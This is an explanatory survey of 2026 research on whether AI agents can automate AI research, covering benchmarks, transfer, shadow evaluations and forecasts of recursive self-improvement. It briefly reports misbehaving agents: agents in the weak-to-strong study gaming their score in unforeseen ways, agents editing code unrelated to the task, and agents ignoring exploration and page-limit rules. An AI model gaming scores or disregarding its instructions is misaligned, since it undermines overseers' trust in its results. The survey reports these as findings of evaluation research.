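Garikaparthi and colleagues made 39 sub-tasks from the datasets and settings used to test the papers' methods. The agent produced valid results for only about a quarter of them, so in most cases it is unknown whether its method worked elsewhere. Two somewhat newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, did not match the deleted method on any of the five main sub-tasks.

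Implementing an idea was at least as hard for the GPT-5 agent as coming up with one. When Garikaparthi and colleagues also told it the core idea of the deleted method, it still failed to beat the older methods. On a reinforcement learning task, it described the idea correctly, but its program never produced the artificial training data that the idea depended on.

Newer models do much better on *MLS-Bench*. Moonshot AI's model page *Kimi K3* lists results for a 30-task subset called MLS-Bench-Lite:

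| Model | Score on MLS-Bench-Lite |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5 |

Kimi K3 was on public leaderboards by 16 July 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. If the best published methods average about 42.6 on these 30 tasks, as they do on all 140, three of the models score clearly higher. Part of the rise may come from longer reasoning, since most of these models ran at their highest effort setting, while Lyu and colleagues had capped reasoning at 10,000 tokens. Still, the claim that agents can't match published methods fits the models of early 2026 better than those of the summer.

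The improvement over 2025 is even larger, although the tests differ. *MLRC-Bench* tested agents on seven research competitions, and the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between a starting method and the top human entrants. Ideas that a language model judged innovative did not tend to perform better, so these judgments are a poor substitute for running the experiment.

### Asked to invent, agents often tune

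Lyu and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, one asking for a new method and the other for engineering improvements. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Qwen scored higher with the engineering instructions, especially after several rounds of revision. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both.

The scores may be equal because the stronger models invent as well as they tune, or because they do much the same thing whatever the instructions. Experts who read the submissions found that Opus tended to tune carefully rather than rewrite the architecture, which supports the second explanation for that model. Gemini made the boldest changes but rarely gave a hypothesis for them.

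The experts also found that agents mostly recombined parts of the published methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Novel components were rare and usually came without a stated reason why they should help. For the three lowest-ranked models, a submission's score depended significantly on which published methods its code resembled, and copying from a good method led to a good score.

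Giving agents more freedom did not help. When Lyu and colleagues let agents edit more of the code, the agents often changed things unrelated to the task and did worse. When the team removed the limit on model size in vision and reinforcement learning tasks, average scores did not consistently rise, but some submissions beat the best published method simply by using a bigger model.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave newer models almost complete freedom in *AI4AI-Bench*. Each of the ten tasks starts from the code of a real research project that trains or modifies a model. An agent has four hours on one processor to improve the code, guided by a quick approximate test. The team then runs the submitted code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and measures the result with a program the agent never had access to. Because only the code counts, an agent can't submit a model that happened to train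 well.

The original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value that the measure allows scores 1.0. Between them,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance to the best value that the agent closed)

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.250, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.191 and Kimi K3 0.174. More than 40% of all attempts scored below 0.1, which is worse than the code the agent started from. Successes look small on this scale because some of the best values, such as perfect prediction of every word in a text, are out of reach.

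Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the changes in 263 submissions. In 141, the agent had changed only how it ran training, such as the length, the learning rate or the choice of which saved version of the model to keep. In the other 122, it had also changed how the model learns, through the loss function, the update rule, the training data or the source of supervision. Submissions in this second group averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 64% at the highest.

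Stronger models made more changes to the learning algorithm, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the strength of the models. It is still evidence that tuning is not always the safer way to a high score. Rewarding these scores would, on average, reinforce changes to the learning algorithm.

But a change to how a model learns can be very specific to its task. In one project, the original code used reinforcement learning to teach a language model a board puzzle. Agents with perfect scores generated many boards, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves. This solution was sensible, but it works only where a program can already find the best moves. Without this task, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to about 0.20.

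In another project, the original code removes weights from a language model in a single pass, with no further training. One agent added two rounds of training after the removal and cut the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53.4 to about 13. *AI4AI-Bench* allowed this change, which suggests that the task might be better posed differently, but a test with locked training settings would have forbidden it. Locking settings makes it easier to tell what caused a gain, but it also rules out some changes a good researcher would consider.

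### What carried over to unfamiliar settings

Lyu and colleagues tested for transfer in two ways, with nearly opposite results. In the main runs, they chose one setting of each task in advance that was unlike the others and tracked its scores separately. At first, agents usually did worse in that setting. By the final submission, the gap had shrunk for most models, especially the strong ones. The agents' revisions had improved the method in general, not just its fit to the usual settings.

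In the second experiment, the team showed the system two of a task's three settings and hid the third. They optimized much harder, using one of two methods. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program, ran with Gemini 3.1 Pro. TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single problem and rewards exceptional results over average ones, ran with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. With both methods, scores held steady or rose in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one.

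The amount of optimization probably explains some of the contrast. An agent with three test runs has little chance to fit accidental features of a setting, but a search or training process that runs many experiments keeps whatever raises the visible scores. If agents in the main runs also received scores from the unlike setting, they could have worked on that weakness directly. Either way, this result is the closest to what critics worry about, because the process optimized a score and the gains did not carry over. The result covers few tasks, and the team applied TTT-Discover to only two.

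Anthropic tested transfer with a more capable system on a problem from AI safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, many of them wrong. The situation resembles that of people who must supervise an AI more capable than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered:

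PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student reaches 80% accuracy when trained on true labels but 75% when trained on the teacher's labels. The PGR is then 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had an advantage because they worked for a total of 800 hours and were free to invent methods. They could also check their score on the test set as often as they liked, so the test set had become a validation set. They sometimes gamed the score in ways the researchers had not foreseen.

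The transfer tests are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to judging mathematical answers and computer programs, retuning the settings but keeping the methods the same. The highest-scoring idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but not on programs, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for programs.

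They also tried one of the better ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's own training system. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two answers it prefers, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Estimate how far to trust the weak teacher's label on each example, from the teacher's confidence and how consistent the strong model's preferences are.
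3. Combine the two sources into a probability that each label is right.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities, then repeat the estimate and the training with its improved predictions.

On the production data, the best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The larger model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking for a single-letter answer was too simple a way to get the preferences, and that the idea itself may still work.

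One of the two ideas transferred fully to new kinds of data, and the only attempt at production scale showed no clear gain. Three trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures had an identifiable cause. Each method relied on the strong model producing useful judgments before training, and failed when it didn't. A person who understood the method could have predicted this, and it would be useful to know whether the agents could have too.

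Two details count in the agents' favour. They often ran ablations without being told to, removing parts of a method to find out which ones mattered. Their methods also stopped getting more complicated while the score kept rising, so the agents were not just adding tricks.

Wen and colleagues found that their agents soon gathered around a few approaches unless each was given a different broad direction to start from. With these directions, the group improved faster and reached a higher score. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw GPT-5 settle on one approach too. In more than 20 runs on teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones, every method combined a small add-on network with a penalty for changing important weights, though each had a different name.

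### The argument from mathematics

The strongest evidence against this comes from outside machine learning. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Earlier that autumn, an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute had offered a million dollars each.

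These proofs would be hard to explain if training on checkable results only taught models to repeat standard techniques. The companies have published little about how they trained the models that found the proofs, but the general approach is known. Developers first built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems whose answers a program can check. More of this training may explain the newer models' success, but so may larger networks, better data or more computing time for each problem. Outsiders can't separate these causes, and they don't know how much the models practised on machine learning experiments.

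In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research will go the same way as math. He expects systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months.

The philosopher Toby Ord sees little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this objection but replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, through great persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

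Patel thinks these strengths should matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, so a machine that settles a thousand minor conjectures may add little. AI companies mainly want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use a recipe that nobody understands. Patel's example is the Transformer. Researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, was useful before the 2017 Transformer paper, and an AI researcher who has studied the history thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

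The argument also needs a score that tracks real progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who had written that most of the work is defining such a score without inviting gaming. Patel names several candidates, such as prediction error on text kept out of training, or how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Patel adds that general advances improve results on many measures at once. For example, the Transformer was built for translation but also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

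That last point is a claim about transfer, meaning whether changes that raise one score also raise others. If most do, the distinction between a method and a tuned instance matters less in practice. The history of the Transformer does not establish that most do, because the example was chosen for its success. Many optimizers appeared to beat AdamW in one paper but never caught on, which suggests the opposite. Estimating how often score gains transfer requires following all the changes that raised a score, not only the famous ones. The trials by Lyu and Wen and their colleagues begin to do this.

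Not everyone shares Patel's forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%.

### Where proofs and experiments differ

The comparison with mathematics is weakest in how each field checks its results. Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, accepts a correct proof and rejects a faulty one regardless of how many attempts failed before, so a system can try a million approaches and keep the one that works. The companies released versions of the VP ≠ VNP proofs for Lean.

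Experimental results are noisy, so trying more changes also produces more false successes. A researcher can fix this with little extra compute by repeating the most promising experiments several times. Patel's favourite measure, prediction error on held-out text, is also less noisy than most because it averages over very many words.

Repeating an experiment doesn't solve the other difficulty, which is that it tests particular conditions. A theorem about all matrices covers even those nobody has examined, but an experiment with a small model on one dataset establishes something only about that model and dataset. The only certain way to find out whether the result holds for a model a thousand times larger is an expensive run at that scale.

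Human researchers deal with this by choosing small experiments that predict large ones. Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents can do the same, using five tasks on training language models. In the main runs, an agent could test its method three times on a model with 345 million weights. In this version, it could split the computing power of the first two tests among up to 20 smaller ones. They measured computing power as model size multiplied by the amount of training text, so the two tests equaled about 13 runs of the smallest model, with 51 million weights, on the same amount of text.

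Final scores generally fell when the agents had more choice, even though they could still have run the two full tests. Only GPT-5.4 improved. Claude Opus 4.6 used its budget aggressively and still did worse. Lyu and colleagues conclude that these models lacked the judgement to choose informative experiments. No one has published the same test for the models of late 2026, and it would be one of the most direct ways to check Patel's forecast.

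People also posed the famous problems that AI has solved. A statement such as VP ≠ VNP is precise, and mathematicians had agreed for decades that it was worth proving. Prediction error is also exact, but an AI developer must first decide what the model is for and choose held-out text to match. Patel reports a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and artificial text. But a filter that favours textbooks will look better if the held-out text resembles textbooks than if it resembles conversation.

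These differences narrow Patel's argument without refuting it. A company only needs a method that works in its own next model, and it can afford a few large runs to check the most promising candidates. In work that Patel cites, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of its use of AI. Agents at such a company could produce many useful improvements even if most of their ideas failed elsewhere, but they would produce fewer general methods that outside researchers could reuse.

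### Scoring in several settings

The transfer results suggest scoring each change on several datasets rather than one, and combining the scores so that a failure on any dataset substantially lowers the reward. Suppose a standard method scores 0.5 on each of three datasets. A trick suited to the first raises the score there to 0.8 but lowers the other two to 0.4, while a more general change raises all three scores to 0.55.

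| Reward | Trick | General change |
|---|---|---|
| First setting only | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Average of three settings | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean of three settings | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Training would favour the trick by a wide margin under the first reward. It would favour the general change under either of the others, more clearly with the geometric mean.

This doesn't remove the incentive to use standard techniques that help almost everywhere, such as averaging five networks or training for longer. A limit on model size addresses averaging, because five networks have five times as many weights, and locked training settings prevent longer training. *MLS-Bench* combines all of these rules, so its design could be used to train agents as well as test them. Chi and colleagues also had training in mind when they gave *AI4AI-Bench* a continuous score, which separates a near miss from a complete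 failure.

There have to be many settings, and they have to differ substantially. TTT-Discover received scores from two settings and still overfitted to them. Wen and colleagues found that tricks that exploited patterns in their mathematics and programming data also worked on harder questions of the same kind, so testing on those questions was not enough of a check. They recommend that agents improve their methods on several datasets from different fields, and that researchers then test the results on datasets not used in the work.

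Compute is the main obstacle. Running every *MLS-Bench* task once takes about 705 hours on an H100, a processor common in AI data centres. Training on all 140 tasks with 128 attempts at each, a group size that Si and colleagues used, would take about 90,000 hours per round, even if each attempt involved only one test. The 30-task version would take about 13,000. A developer could reduce this by scoring most attempts in one setting and running the full set of settings only for those that look promising. The setting used for the initial scoring would have to change from round to round, or the policy would learn to suit it.

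## Does skill at raising scores extend to choosing what to study?

An agent working on a benchmark starts with a question and a measure of success that someone else chose. A researcher without a benchmark has to find a question worth asking, think of hypotheses that could answer it, decide what evidence would confirm them or rule them out, and notice when a line of work has failed. A benchmark gives an agent no practice at choosing questions, and it rewards the other decisions only if they raise the score.

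No program can grade these decisions directly. Testers have relied on expert reviewers, citation counts and comparisons with what human researchers chose.

### The questions of two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer, and writes its own paper on the question. The original paper's authors, who have spent months on that question, then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

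Other developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but an acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

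Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The question in one was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, by changing its weights. The other was about TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions from tables without further training for each dataset. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it received. Without the correct answers for the new data, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

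Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each agent had web access, rented graphics processors, $3,000 to spend on model use, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and ask a separate copy of the model to review its finished paper.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
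| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, though nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ideas. But the agents struggled to test those hypotheses properly and respond to the results.

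### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures, including poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The agents relied mostly on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

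The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. In about 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing copy of the model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents answered by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

The agents also rarely started again after a failure. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then stuck with a paper about negative results, with more than 100 hours left. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Because the agents began with their most ambitious idea and dropped each idea after a weak test, they tended to end up with their least interesting one. If a quick experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that gives up after one negative result will discard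 70% of its correct hypotheses.

The other two failures were underusing resources and ignoring instructions. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Both ignored rules about how long to explore, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified their papers.

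Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. The agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, leaving little for larger experiments. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it too ended with a negative result and no new method.

### How far two cases go

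Two papers are a small sample, and both graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the question themselves and might have preferred their own approach. They co-authored the shadow study, and some of its lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The team released the reviews, and the logs for one of the two papers, so that others can check the graders' judgment.

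The agents had a week for questions that had taken people months, and no human researcher attempted them under the same limits. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the graders objected to which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran. The agents also had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent to write its negative paper after its six ideas failed. A human researcher in that position might have written to a supervisor instead.

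People chose both questions, so shadow evaluations test only what agents do once they have a question. Even when agents form their own ideas, someone usually supplies the topic. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents do everything from forming ideas to writing papers, but started them from 13 seed topics in computer science.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that also formulated the question. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed the five resulting papers twice. They rated correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but novelty at only 3.0 and 2.2, and how widely the findings applied at 2.6 and 2.0. They rated the questions at 3.2 and 3.4. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought a reader could partly predict the main answer from the experiment's design. This is a serious weakness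 in a research question, since an experiment with a predictable answer teaches little. The ratings may be generous, because in the shadow evaluations the AI reviewer mostly recommended a "weak reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright.

### Predicting which ideas others will use

TastyBench, an early-stage benchmark, tests whether a model can tell in advance which ideas other researchers will take up. Its creators collected 200 papers from early 2024 with at least 20 citations each and kept the 38 that proposed reinforcement learning algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They ranked these by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations:

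V(t) = dC/dt

Here C is the number of citations so far and t is the time since publication. The creators averaged the rate over 15 months. They removed the results from a description of each idea and asked language models to choose between pairs of ideas. They calculated a ranking from these choices, as chess federations do from game results, and measured its correlation with the ranking by citation rate.

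Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective with all three prompts. Longer technical summaries didn't help much. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. The models might also have recognised famous papers from their training data, which should have made the task easier.

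The test is too small to rule out modest skill. With 38 papers, a model that guessed at random would get a correlation between −0.32 and 0.32 about 95% of the time. Nobody measured how well human researchers do at the task, so the test can't show that the models are worse than people. All three models are about a year old.

Citations are a questionable measure of research judgment. A paper can attract them because its authors are famous, its code is easy to use or its topic is fashionable. The benchmark's creators chose citation velocity because it favours practical improvements that many researchers can apply quickly. That makes it a poor guide to an unfashionable idea that proves useful ten years later, as neural networks did. Training a model to predict citations would again mean training on a score, and the model would learn what is popular.

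### Judgment and checkable skills in late 2026

Newer tests show improvement in the skills that AI research requires, according to METR measurements reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled about every four months. METR has now added much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

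Results are weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated models from a year ago "clearly below the bar" at designing tests and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. That bar is presumably lower than producing designs METR's researchers would find useful.

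Designing a test of AI systems is a good way to assess research judgment, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what result would count as evidence. These are two of the decisions that a fixed score leaves out. However, METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In a further test, described in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compared Claude's proposed next step at difficult moments in real research sessions with the step a human researcher had taken. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If a match means a choice at least as good as the human's, Claude still chose worse in about a third of cases in April. Claude was also choosing steps within projects whose questions people had already set.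 The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at the larger decision of when to abandon the whole approach.

Time horizons measured on benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and in OpenAI's and Google's own work, using figures the companies published. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Poor judgment by the models could explain part of this gap, and so could unclear instructions or background knowledge that employees have and the models lack.

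### What it means for Claude to lead research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This share is one of three measures it presents of how fast AI companies are moving.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, messages and documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the task's automation from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. It did not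 work fully autonomously in any of the categories measured.

The 26% comes from a developer's model rating that developer's own model, so it needs outside confirmation. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to check such figures. The rise since February is more convincing than the 26% itself if the method stayed the same, because a constant bias would affect both months' figures.

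The figure is also limited as evidence about choosing a direction because, by definition, a person still gives the high-level instruction in work that Claude leads. The tasks may include planning experiments, but a share of tasks doesn't show how much each one matters. If one task in a hundred decides whether the other 99 are worth doing, Claude could lead 99% of the tasks without making that decision.

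Ordinary programming shows a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This may reflect what people wanted to delegate as much as what Claude was able to do.

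### Breadth in place of judgment

A researcher who can do only one project a year has to choose it well. A company with thousands of agents could try many directions and keep what works, so good judgment might matter less to it. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, by a developer who worked on Google's PaLM 2 model, takes roughly this view. The developer has not yet seen a model come up with a simple, neat research idea, but suggests this may not matter much for automated research.

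METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which gives the argument some support. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers that more AI labour roughly doubled the speed of research before a shortage of computing power for experiments held it back.

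The doubling slightly overstates the effect, because METR attributes only most of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused between half and all of it, AI labour made research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The public also can't check the reasoning in detail, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's researchers were still supervising the work, so the speedup shows what many agents add to human judgment, not that they can replace it.

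Suppose an experienced researcher chooses a good direction 20% of the time and an agent only 2%. Agents would need 11 independent tries to match the researcher's chance of finding at least one good direction, since 1 − 0.98¹¹ is about 20%. If an agent's project costs less than an eleventh as much as a researcher's, replacing the researcher's project with 11 agent projects looks cheaper.

Someone still has to recognise the good result. Suppose the check accepts every good project but also 5% of the bad ones.

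| | One researcher's project | 11 agent projects |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects accepted, on average | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Bad projects accepted, on average | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Share of accepted projects that are good | 83% | 29% |

Trying many projects therefore moves the need for judgment from the start of each project to the end. This is manageable when the check is an experiment that is easy to run. If a second, independent run also passes only 5% of the bad projects, the share of good ones among the agents' accepted projects rises to 89%. A second AI reviewer may help much less with an open-ended paper, since two reviewers with similar training can make the same mistake.

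The agents also have to try different directions. If all 11 pursue the same one, the chance that it is good stays at 2%. Anthropic's agents, which studied how to train strong models with weaker ones, soon converged on a few approaches unless researchers gave them different starting directions. Davidson notes that some methods may show their value only in very large training runs. No company can afford to try thousands of those.

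### Is training on scores responsible?

The companies behind these models disclose little about their training, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap comes from outcome rewards, but the general pattern is what critics would predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that its measures emphasize programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well, and that other skills may not have sped up as much.

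But judgment could lag for other reasons. Published papers describe many finished experiments but rarely explain why someone abandoned a project, so a language model has few examples of that decision to learn from, even before any training on rewards. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that their agents managed time badly because they had learned from the writing of humans, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours as an agent can.

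Two findings count against the idea that rewards for results damage judgment. First, scores on METR's design task and Anthropic's next-step test rose while companies were relying heavily on reinforcement learning, though other parts of the training changed too. Second, the agents in the shadow evaluations knew that reviewers would grade their papers, yet they gave up their more marketable claims when the experiments failed. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, although seven of the 11 collaborators had expected selective reporting.

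Outcome rewards most clearly affect breadth. Training on them can narrow a model to a few familiar ideas, as it did in Si and colleagues' experiments. A company that ran many agents to make up for weak judgment would then pay to explore the same few directions repeatedly. Research on keeping a model's ideas varied therefore matters even to people who think judgment is unimportant.

A direct test would train one of two copies of a model on experimental scores, then give both copies the same unpublished questions. Expert graders could compare how the copies choose evidence and when they change course. The developer could use many more than two questions, because the graders would only be looking for a difference between the copies, whose work wouldn't have to reach the standard of a top conference.

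Training on research judgment itself would be much harder, because the reward would have to come from a judge. If a careful expert review takes two days, reviewing a single group of 128 papers would take 256 days of expert time. AI reviewers are much cheaper, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable one could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. It would have to tell good papers from bad, because a model learns nothing if every paper gets the same verdict. But both papers in the team's main runs deserved rejection, so they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.
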